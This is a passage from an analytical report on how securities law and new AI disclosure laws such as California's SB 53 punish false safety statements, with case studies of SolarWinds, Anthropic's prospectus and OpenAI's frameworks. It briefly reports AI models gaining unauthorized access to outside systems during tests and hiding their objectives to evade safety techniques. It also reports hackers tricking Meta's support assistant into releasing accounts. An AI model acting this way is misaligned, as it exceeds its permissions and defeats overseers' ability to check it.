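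The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. Much of its evidence came from staff who had complained about security weaknesses. In one 2018 internal presentation, an engineer called the company's remote access setup "not very secure".

In July 2024 the trial judge, Paul Engelmayer, dismissed most of the case. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025) recounts that he considered the claims in press releases, blog posts and podcasts too vague to support a lawsuit. He also rejected the SEC's claims about what SolarWinds told investors just after discovering the breach, because the SEC was relying on hindsight about an investigation that had barely begun. But he let the SEC pursue its claims about the Security Statement's description of passwords and access controls. Although the statement was on a public website rather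 than in an SEC filing, investors could read it, so it was part of the total mix of information.

System cards and frontier AI frameworks are also public documents on company websites, so under this reasoning a developer with public shareholders could already face a fraud claim over a specific false statement in either.

The rest of the SEC's case weakened after both sides exchanged evidence. In a joint statement of facts in 2025, the SEC acknowledged that SolarWinds had implemented practices that the Security Statement described, including rules on password complexity, access based on employees' roles, and several kinds of security testing. The two sides announced a settlement in July 2025 but never completed it, and in November the SEC dropped the case for good. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC added that the decision doesn't necessarily reflect its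 position on any other case.

Engineers' complaints can mislead an investigator because engineers mostly write about what is broken. Suppose a company enforces strong passwords on 970 of its 1,000 systems. Its engineers will send emails about the other 30, and a lawyer who reads only those emails might conclude that the company has no password policy. To prove that the statement "we enforce strong passwords" is false, the lawyer would need to count the systems and persuade a court that 30 exceptions were too many.

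Using such complaints as evidence also has a drawback. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared the SEC's approach would discourage security staff from writing down the vulnerabilities they found.

SolarWinds did pay something. It had settled a class action by investors for $26 million in 2022, well before the SEC gave up.

### Exaggerated claims about AI products

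The SEC has had more success against companies that lied about whether their AI worked or existed. In March 2024 it settled with Delphia, an investment adviser that had said it used machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments. Delphia had not built such a system, and it paid $225,000. Global Predictions, another adviser that had made false claims about AI, settled the same day for $175,000.

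Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders and said it eliminated the need for human order-takers. In January 2025 the SEC found that people had stepped in on the vast majority of orders. It imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances. Three months later the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. Saniger had raised more than $40 million after telling investors that the app completed over 90% of purchases automatically. Prosecutors alleged that the true rate was effectively zero and that contract workers in the Philippines filled in the checkout forms.

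An investigator could check each of these claims by asking to see the algorithm or counting the orders people had handled, without having to estimate a probability or decide what counts as "meaningful".

Some consumer protection cases are more closely related to safety. Evolv sold AI-powered scanners for detecting weapons at school entrances. In October 2022, one scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of making deceptive claims in 2024, and the settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. In 2025, the FTC also acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In independent tests, the tool was 53% accurate on ordinary text.

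Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarizes hospital patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general thought the figure was probably wrong, which the company denied. They settled in 2024 without a fine, and Pieces agreed to disclose the meaning of any such figure it advertised and how it had calculated it. The settlement made future claims easier to check but did not determine whether the original figure was false.

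### What the evidence was

| Statement | Main evidence against it | Time from the harm to SEC action | Payments over the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vale: all dams certified stable | Manipulated audits and a factor of safety of 1.09 | 39 months | $55.9 million to the SEC |
| Massey: low injury rate | Hidden hazard records and a recount of accidents | None; investors sued within weeks | $265 million to investors |
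| BP: progress in process safety | Internal rules on where the new system applied | None; investors sued within weeks | No class settlement |
| BP: 5,000 barrels a day | Internal estimates of the flow | 31 months | $525 million to the SEC, $175 million to investors |
| Boeing: as safe as any airplane | An internal safety review | 42 months from the second crash | $201 million to the SEC |
| SolarWinds: good security practices | Engineers' complaints | 34 months | $26 million to investors |

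The strongest evidence was a number or formal finding that the company had recorded before it made the statement or while it was still repeating it. Complaints from individual engineers were weaker because the company could reply that they described exceptions. When a case depended on a general commitment or an opinion, the defendant usually won unless its own reviewers had formally reached a different conclusion, as at Boeing. These outcomes are roughly what one would expect under the rules on opinions and omissions.

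Six statements from five companies are too few to support a precise rule, and settlements depend on more than the evidence. For example, BP had far more money than SolarWinds, and its spill did far more damage to its share price.

The delays would matter more for AI. The SEC took about two and a half to three and a half years to act after each disaster. Vale's other dams were still standing by then, so a ruling about Vale's audits could still protect people. A frontier developer might replace its model ten times in the same period.

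### The cases nobody brings

These companies came to court mainly because something went wrong. Suppose 100 companies overstate the safety of their equipment, and each has a 2% chance of a disaster every year. After ten years, about 18 will have had a disaster, and investigators may have found the false statements. The other 82 will have overstated their safety too, without anyone noticing.

The problem is much worse for rarer disasters. If five AI developers each hid a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be about 0.5%. A lack of court cases would then be almost no evidence of whether the developers had been honest.

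The bias also works in the other direction. After a disaster, investigators read millions of internal documents and find warnings. But a large engineering company probably always has some alarming emails on file, and nobody searches the files of companies whose dams didn't fail. Without those files for comparison, it is hard to tell whether the warnings at a company like SolarWinds were unusual.

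The cases over AI products are a partial exception. During a 2021 examination of Delphia, three years before the settlement, SEC staff learned that the firm's system didn't exist, and a set of test documents was enough to disprove Workado's claim. Regulators can catch a false statement before anyone gets hurt if they routinely inspect companies and can test the claim. The SEC can examine investment advisers routinely, but it has no similar power to inspect AI labs.

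### Why private suits may become rarer

The SEC has said that it will concentrate on fraudulent disclosure about cybersecurity, and Tannenbaum and colleagues expect it to focus on egregious misstatements that cost investors money. Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation* describes so little enforcement that a pattern is hard to see. Private suits would normally make up for some of the missing enforcement, as they did at Massey and SolarWinds. But since September 2025 the SEC has allowed companies to go public with clauses that send investors' claims to arbitration.

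The SEC's *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements of Issuers With Certain Mandatory* (2025) relies on the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, which requires courts to enforce agreements to arbitrate. In a 2013 antitrust case, the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement even though arbitrating alone would have cost the plaintiff more than it could win. The SEC reasoned that the same applies under securities law, because Congress never clearly exempted it from the 1925 law. The SEC took no view on whether any particular clause is enforceable or whether such clauses are a good idea, but it acknowledged that they could deter or prevent some investors from suing.

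The main reason is that arbitration usually rules out class actions. An investor who lost $2,000 won't hire a $300,000 expert to prove that a dam was unstable. If 50,000 investors with the same loss sue together, the expert costs each of them $6.

Two companies are known to have adopted such clauses. Zion Oil & Gas was first, on December 1, 2025. Its board changed the bylaws under Texas law without a shareholder vote, according to Mondaq's *Reactions to the SEC’s Change in Policy to Mandatory Arbitration Provisions*. The second was SpaceX, which has owned the frontier AI developer xAI since early 2026 and went public that June. Its initial public offering raised $75 billion, the most of any to date, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC’s New* (2026).

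Mohsen Manesh, a law professor, explains in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) that SpaceX's bylaws first send every shareholder dispute to the Texas Business Court, a state court that opened in 2024. Only federal courts can hear claims under the 1934 Act, so the Business Court must turn away securities fraud claims, which then go to arbitration under the bylaws. Section 11 claims stay in the Business Court. Shareholders can't bring a class action in either place, and the ban also protects the underwriters.

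The ban on class actions is legally stronger in arbitration, where the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 supports it, than in the Business Court, where a judge could find that it violates the Securities Act of 1933's rule against waiving investors' rights. Section 11 class actions against SpaceX might therefore continue even if fraud class actions don't.

SpaceX also requires shareholders to own 3% of the company, about $53 billion of stock at the offering price, before they can sue its managers on the company's behalf. Boeing's shareholders brought such a suit over the board's oversight of the 737 MAX and settled it in 2021 for $237.5 million, more than Boeing later paid the SEC.

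Three large public pension systems have already complained to SpaceX about its governance, including the arbitration clause, according to IR Impact's *Shareholder advocacy group challenges SpaceX governance ahead of blockbuster $1.75 trn IPO* (2026). Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises big investors on how to vote, may recommend voting against directors who adopt such a clause. In Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, lawyers say that someone will certainly challenge the clauses in court and that SpaceX could end up with an impractical number of separate arbitrations. The bylaws are meant to prevent that by putting similar claims on hold while the first one is decided, but the result of the first doesn't bind the other investors.

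Whether other AI developers can require arbitration, as SpaceX does, depends partly on where they are incorporated. Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated in Delaware, which passed a law in 2025 restricting arbitration clauses in corporate charters and bylaws. Consumer Finance Monitor describes the law as a ban on forcing "internal corporate claims" into arbitration. *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses for Federal Securities* (2026), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that the law doesn't cover federal securities claims. Even if it does, a court might hold that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 overrides it.

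A bylaw can bind only shareholders, so it would not stop the people at the concert from suing under an AI disclosure law. But a developer could limit suits by customers by putting an arbitration clause and a ban on class actions in its terms of service. To let customers sue together over a false risk filing, Congress would have to say in the statute that such clauses don't apply.

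## What companies tell investors about AI risk

Public companies already describe AI risks in filings that carry liability for misstatements, and a growing share mention AI in their risk factors. Most of these companies don't build frontier models, but their filings show what companies write about AI when investors can sue over what they say.

### How common the warnings are

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched the annual reports of more than 7,000 US public companies for terms such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% in reports for 2020 to 43% in reports for 2024. The researchers checked 385 matches by hand and found that only two had nothing to do with AI.

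Large companies are more likely to include a warning. Among the large US companies in the S&P 500 index, the share that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Allmendinger and colleagues cite these figures from the Conference Board, a business research group.

Many of the warnings are short and general. The reports for 2024 averaged 2.7 distinct sentences on AI risk per company. About a quarter of companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in the description of their business. Some of them may fear a competitor's or hacker's AI, but others may have copied a common warning. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also closely read 444 sentences from 50 companies and found that legal and competitive risks were the most common. Many passages were generic or gave no detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

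Companies also use their filings to promote AI. Strauss and colleagues found that about two-thirds of some 7,800 filings on AI were overwhelmingly positive.

### Comparing warnings with incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues compared 9,001 AI incidents since 2016 with 18,229 filings from 328 companies to see whether companies warn investors about the harms that actually happen, which a count of mentions can't show.

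The researchers sorted the incidents from three public databases into 24 kinds of harm, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities, and sorted the AI warnings in companies' risk factors the same way. For each incident, they checked whether the company that provided or used the AI system had already warned of that kind of harm, and whether it did so in its next annual or quarterly report.

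Most incidents dropped out. In 6,771 cases no company that files with the SEC was involved, and in another 329 there was no suitable filing before or after the incident. That left 1,901:

| Warned of that kind of harm before the incident? | Disclosed it afterwards? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 845 | 44.5% |
| No | Yes | 99 | 5.2% |
| Yes | No | 7 | 0.4% |
| No | No | 950 | 50.0% |

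Companies disclosed the kind of harm for 67% of the 796 system failures, which include errors, breakdowns and attacks on AI systems. They did so for only four (2%) of the 169 incidents involving disinformation, damage to the news media or concentration of power.

Companies list only a few risks, but that alone doesn't explain the gap. The researchers shuffled the kinds of harm among each company's incidents in the same year and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. If warnings had been unrelated to the kind of harm, companies would have warned in advance of about 29% of the harms to society, but they actually warned of 1%.

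A likely reason is that a person injured by an AI system can sue the company, but no particular person can sue over a weaker press. Allmendinger and colleagues favor this explanation but can't confirm it, because they could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost those companies.

Companies failed to disclose the kind of harm involved in 68% of incidents in 2022, but only 26% in the first half of 2026. Disclosure of harms to society barely improved.

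### What counts as a warning

The study counts even vague warnings as disclosure, so the improvement may mean less than it seems to. For example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot made things up in long conversations, and the study counted that risk as disclosed because Microsoft had written, "AI algorithms may be flawed."

The researchers sampled 94 incidents for which the company had disclosed the kind of harm in filings both before and after the incident. In 89 of them, a passage in the earlier filing described the harm that occurred. But 43 of those passages were general warnings like Microsoft's, and only 46 concerned the same kind of AI system. Tesla accounted for 26 of the 46. It had told investors that its vehicles had been in accidents and that it expected more, including fatal ones.

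A match therefore shows that a company mentioned a kind of harm, but not that an investor could have learned how likely or serious it was. A missing match doesn't prove that the company broke the law, since one misleading search result, for example, may well be immaterial to a company as large as Alphabet. The researchers also looked only at passages that mention AI, so a company that warned of defective products in general would have no match.

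The result depends partly on how finely the harms are sorted. With seven broad categories instead of 24, the share of incidents that companies never disclosed falls from 50% to 42%. If a warning about any AI harm counts as disclosure, the share falls to 26%.

Claude Opus 5.5 labeled every incident and passage and quoted the words that supported each label. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, relabeled some of them, and the researchers settled disagreements by hand. A human coder also checked 100 incidents and 100 passages. The coder's agreement with Opus was 0.92 for the incidents and 0.89 for the passages, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

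Random labeling errors are therefore unlikely to explain the gap between 67% and 2%. The check on the 94 matches is weaker evidence, because both coders were Anthropic models and might have made the same mistakes.

The study is more informative about Alphabet and Tesla than about frontier developers. Five large companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. The study left out OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was filing with the SEC, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Deliberate misuse makes up 43% of all incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, partly because the records often omit whose AI system the attackers used.

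### What companies write after an incident

Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents to investors. Where a company had warned of the relevant kind of harm both before and after an incident, it usually left the passage unchanged (45%) or edited it without adding anything about that kind of harm (44%).

In April 2026, hackers began tricking Meta's AI support assistant into handing over other people's Instagram accounts, including the former Obama White House account. In its January annual report, Meta had warned about attacks on its AI systems. Its next filing reworded the warning but added nothing about this kind of risk.

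A company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened, as the Ninth Circuit held in the Alphabet and Facebook cases. The SEC has brought similar charges. Facebook agreed to pay $100 million in 2019 over its warnings about the misuse of user data, and Altaba, formerly Yahoo, agreed to pay $35 million in 2018 over a data breach. Meta could reply that the theft of some Instagram accounts was immaterial to a company of its size.

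Companies seem to add AI warnings mainly when others do. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 times a company began warning of a particular kind of AI harm. Only 6% of these new warnings came within a year of an incident of that kind at the same company. Most of them (94%) came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. At the end of 2022, one company in the sample warned that AI could contribute to cyberattacks or weapons, and by the third quarter of 2026, 45% did.

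### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic's registration statement is the most direct evidence so far of what a frontier developer writes when Section 11 applies. The company submitted a draft confidentially on June 1, 2026 and filed publicly on October 26. The SEC declared the statement effective on November 18, and Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

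Under the Section 11 formula, buyers can claim damages only if the shares are worth less than $83 when they sue or sell. A company could therefore go unpunished for a false statement about catastrophic risk because its business was doing well.

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

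The most famous warning, from Anthropic's SEC filing, is that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The full sentence, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". The sentence is only about whether people have raised concerns, which they certainly have, so it would be true even if AI were harmless.

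The sentence also doesn't show how worried they are, since someone who put the chance of AI destroying humanity at one in a million could have written it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put that chance at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10%, according to the website The State of AI.

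Other passages are more informative. Nolan quotes Anthropic's statement that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". A misaligned model could undermine that work. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

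The most specific passage describes events that had already happened. During cybersecurity tests, four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to outside organizations. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more passwords and other credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Mills reports that Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. An investigator could check most of this account against the logs.

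Anthropic also acknowledges that its safeguards have already failed, rather than describing failure only as a possibility. It says that they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

### One risk in two documents

Anthropic's prospectus describes its models' potential to help people seeking chemical and biological weapons more definitely than its system card does, but in less detail. ABC News quotes the company telling investors that its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" seeking such weapons. The sentence contains no model names, tests or scores, and no explanation of what kind of help would be meaningful.

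The September 2026 system card reported the model's virology scores, the level Anthropic had set as notable, and three chemists' conflicting ratings. But it left open whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon.

Both statements could be true, since "malicious actors" might include trained chemists, who could use help that a beginner couldn't. Anthropic also had a legal reason to use the stronger wording in the prospectus, whatever its staff thought of the evidence. Investors can sue a company that plays down a danger, but they are unlikely to lose money because it exaggerated one.

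The prospectus could still be used as evidence in a lawsuit over another document. If Anthropic later claimed that the same models offered no meaningful help with weapons, a plaintiff could quote the prospectus against it. Anthropic itself warns that its public statements about AI risk could become evidence in litigation.

### Candor, legal protection or advertising

Mills calls the document "unusually candid". That seems fair for the passages about unauthorized access and the declining ability to measure alignment, which are embarrassing for a company that markets itself on safety. Candor may also hurt a company politically. Anthropic warns of "political backlash" over its position on AI safety, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

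Before the document became public, The State of AI argued that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk with unusually few consequences. Stating the same views in a registration statement would be different, because Anthropic's officers and directors would have to sign it and large banks would underwrite the sale.

But a warning doesn't commit the company to do anything. Suppose Anthropic releases a model with weak safeguards in 2027, criminals misuse it, and the shares fall to $50. Investors might complain that nobody told them how far safety work had fallen behind. Anthropic could point to its warning that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The warning would protect Anthropic even though the company never promised in it to slow down if this happened.

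AI's risks can also attract investors. Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. The founders wrote in their letter to prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. A reader might take a warning about extinction as evidence that the product is powerful and that Anthropic is the right company to build it. The shares rose on their first day of trading, but that doesn't show how investors weighed the warnings, because Amodei and others had made similar ones publicly for years.

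One way to judge a risk factor is to ask whether a company with much safer models could truthfully have published it. Any AI company could publish the warning about extinction, but an account of how a company's models broke into outside systems could truthfully come only from a company where that had happened. One page of that account would give investors more information than ninety-three pages of general warnings.

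A long disclosure can also omit risks or barely mention them. Chakravorti notes that the prospectus mentions people's overreliance on AI only once, in passing, and never mentions that workers may lose skills by depending on it. These harms fall mainly on customers and their staff.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk factors, according to Ortutay. That is at most about 15% of the document, compared with 28% for Anthropic. SpaceX also had to cover the risks of its rockets and satellites in those pages, which left less room for AI.

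Both companies filed under the same rules and liability provision within five months of each other, so the difference between their filings mainly shows how much freedom a company has to decide what is material. It doesn't show that xAI's models are safer. A smaller share of SpaceX's value depends on AI, which could justify a shorter discussion for investors but wouldn't matter to someone harmed by one of its models.

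OpenAI's prospectus would be a better comparison because the company's business is much closer to Anthropic's. In September 2026 the law firms Cooley and Wachtell were working on OpenAI's stock market listing, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

### The SEC's position

The SEC has declined to write disclosure rules specifically for AI. Allmendinger and colleagues describe the agency as relying on materiality instead, citing Atkins's remarks to its Investor Advisory Committee on December 4, 2025. The guidance the committee recommended that month doesn't bind the SEC.

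Much of that advice was not new. Under its previous chair, Gary Gensler, the SEC had repeatedly warned companies against "AI-washing", or exaggerating what their AI can do. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that by the end of 2024 the SEC already expected companies to define what they meant by AI, describe risks specific to their business and support their claims with evidence.

The SEC has some reason to be cautious about issuing new guidance on AI, which could encourage routine warnings, as its 2011 guidance on cybersecurity did. Relying on materiality also lets a company skip risks that don't matter to its business. But it leaves each company to judge whether a dangerous test result is important enough to mention, and investors may never learn of a result the company omits.

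A company may be following the rules when it leaves out a harm that has no financial consequences for itself, so better enforcement wouldn't fill the largest gap that Allmendinger and colleagues found. Even the cybersecurity rules that the SEC adopted in 2023, twelve years after its first guidance, cover only attacks that matter to investors.

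## AI disclosure laws that already punish false statements

Since January 2026, California has prohibited frontier AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban is weaker than Section 11 because it excuses reasonable, good-faith mistakes, caps fines at $1 million per violation, and does not let people harmed by a false statement sue. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its safety assurances, the complaint's caption cited two older laws instead.

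### What SB 53 requires

The ban is part of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any company that trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

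A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, review it every year and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities and protects its models' weights, but the developer decides what to promise on each. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

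Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report need only include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

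Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public cannot request these documents, but the office will publish anonymized incident totals every year from 2027.

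SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents if they report violations to the attorney general. Those employees may be the only people outside management who know that a public statement conflicts with the result of an internal test.

### How the ban compares with Section 11

SB 53 forbids any frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks.

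| | Section 11 | SB 53's ban |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the falsehood | Registration statement | Anywhere, including interviews and blog posts |
| Subject | Anything material to investors | Catastrophic risk, its management and compliance with the framework |
| Omissions | Required facts, and facts needed to keep other statements from misleading | Facts whose absence makes a statement misleading; omitting a required item is a separate violation |
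| Honest mistakes by the company | No excuse | Excused if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable |
| Who can sue | Buyers who can trace their securities to the filing | The attorney general |
| Who can be made to pay | Issuer, signers, directors, underwriters and named experts | Large developers |
| Amount | Fall in price, by the formula | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53's exception for reasonable statements gives the developer something like the due diligence defence, which issuers do not have under Section 11. The standard is in effect negligence. A developer that sincerely called its model safe without testing it could still be liable, because a court could find the statement unreasonable. The law does not specify whether the state or the developer must prove reasonableness.

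The exception covers false statements but not a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Suppose a framework requires two outside reviews before a release, and staff mistakenly count one review twice. The company's claim that it complied might be excused as a reasonable mistake, but the company could still be fined for not following its framework. SB 53 is stricter about broken commitments than about false statements, which gives developers a reason to commit to little in their frameworks.

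The word "material" appears in both the ban and the definition of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only cases where the model does this by giving expert-level help with certain weapons, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

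The attorney general may therefore have to prove that both the error and the danger were material. A developer accused of falsely denying a danger could argue that the danger was too remote to be material, so its statement was not about "catastrophic risk". A court might reject that argument because accepting it would exempt many of the denials that legislators presumably wanted to punish. If the court accepted it, the state would have to establish a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

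An attack that seriously injured sixty people would be large enough to count as a catastrophe under SB 53, but if the developer were fined for a false statement, the victims would receive none of the money.

### What legislators removed

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists ways legislators weakened the bill to satisfy opponents. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and added the exception for reasonable, good-faith statements. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, raised the $100 million revenue threshold for large developers, and made assessments of the risk from internal use confidential.

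The smaller fine gives developers less reason to check their statements. For the developer with a 10% chance of being wrong about nerve agents, a careful review costs $1 million. If the review is enough to make the statement reasonable, it saves at most $100,000 in expected fines (10% of $1 million). Under the original maximum, it would have saved up to $1 million, which could have covered its cost. The developer could lose more if one falsehood counts as several violations or if shareholders also sue.

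A ban on false statements can discourage people from speaking even when the fine is low. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, worried that companies would avoid discussing catastrophic risk because silence would be safer. That is plausible for interviews and blog posts, where developers have no duty to say anything, but a large developer cannot lawfully leave its risk assessments out of a transparency report.

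### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. According to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), it imposes public disclosure duties much like California's and also requires confidential risk summaries every three months. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act's ban on materially false or misleading statements covers these submissions to the state. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said fines could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

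Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by SB 53.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents to regulators. Many developers have signed a Code of Practice that sets out how to comply, including writing a safety framework and sending regulators a report on each model.

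The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more, for an intentional or negligent violation. Violations include giving the Commission misleading information in response to a formal request, but this rule doesn't cover misleading statements to the public. A developer with $40 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation.

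These laws could also lead to more securities lawsuits, because they make developers create records that investors can compare with what they were told. Pao and colleagues cite Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it had to give regulators a fuller account. In 2025 a federal court compared the two accounts and let investors pursue key fraud claims.

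The same court dismissed claims over calling the cars "fully driverless", which investors would have taken to mean only that nobody sat at the wheel, but allowed claims over "Level 4", which has a technical definition. An AI disclosure law that defined terms such as "loss of control" would similarly make developers' statements easier to check.

### What developers published before and after the laws

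The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, which suggests that developers were not becoming steadily more open before SB 53 took effect. The researchers changed the questions between those years, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. The index is only a rough guide to disclosure about catastrophic risk, because many of its questions concern training data, computing power and how people use the models.

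The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has compared what companies did with what their frameworks promised. It campaigns for stricter rules, so its findings are partly those of an advocate. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes several of its cases:

- **xAI** said in August 2025 that it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models.
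- **Google** had promised new evaluations when an update materially improved a model. In February 2026 it updated a mode of Gemini 3 that then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first pointed to its existing evaluations and later said that it had run additional ones.
- **Anthropic** published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project considers it much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, because it defines levels of risk without committing Anthropic to specific safeguards at each.

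The xAI case came before SB 53 took effect. A similar release now could violate the law, because xAI would be breaking a binding framework. Anthropic's approach is probably lawful, since SB 53 lets a company choose its own commitments. A developer can keep its ambitious promises in a voluntary document and put modest ones in the document the state can enforce.

Binding promises may also affect how a company interprets its tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could have forced a costly slowdown. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

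### The Midas Project's accusations against OpenAI

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high". As Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026), the Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

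OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called its framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, though the company acknowledged having no definitive way to measure it. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

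A court could decide much of this dispute without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, because it would first have to determine what the framework promised. OpenAI had explained its interpretation in the model's system card, which would help it argue that it had not misled anyone. The explanation would help less against a charge of breaking the framework, because that violation has no good-faith exception.

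The Midas Project made a simpler accusation in September, about a second OpenAI document. OpenAI had published this document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet what it calls "specific regulatory obligations". According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The system cards for GPT-5.6 Preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers, and the Midas Project counted at least three violations.

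OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project pointed out that this framework does not assess loss of control.

If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its promise. If it assigned them privately, it still had to summarize the results in its transparency reports. Its best defense may be that the older assessments covered the same risks, but that is harder to argue in the case of loss of control. This accusation would be much easier to prove than a claim that OpenAI had understated the danger, because anyone can check whether a system card contains a tier.

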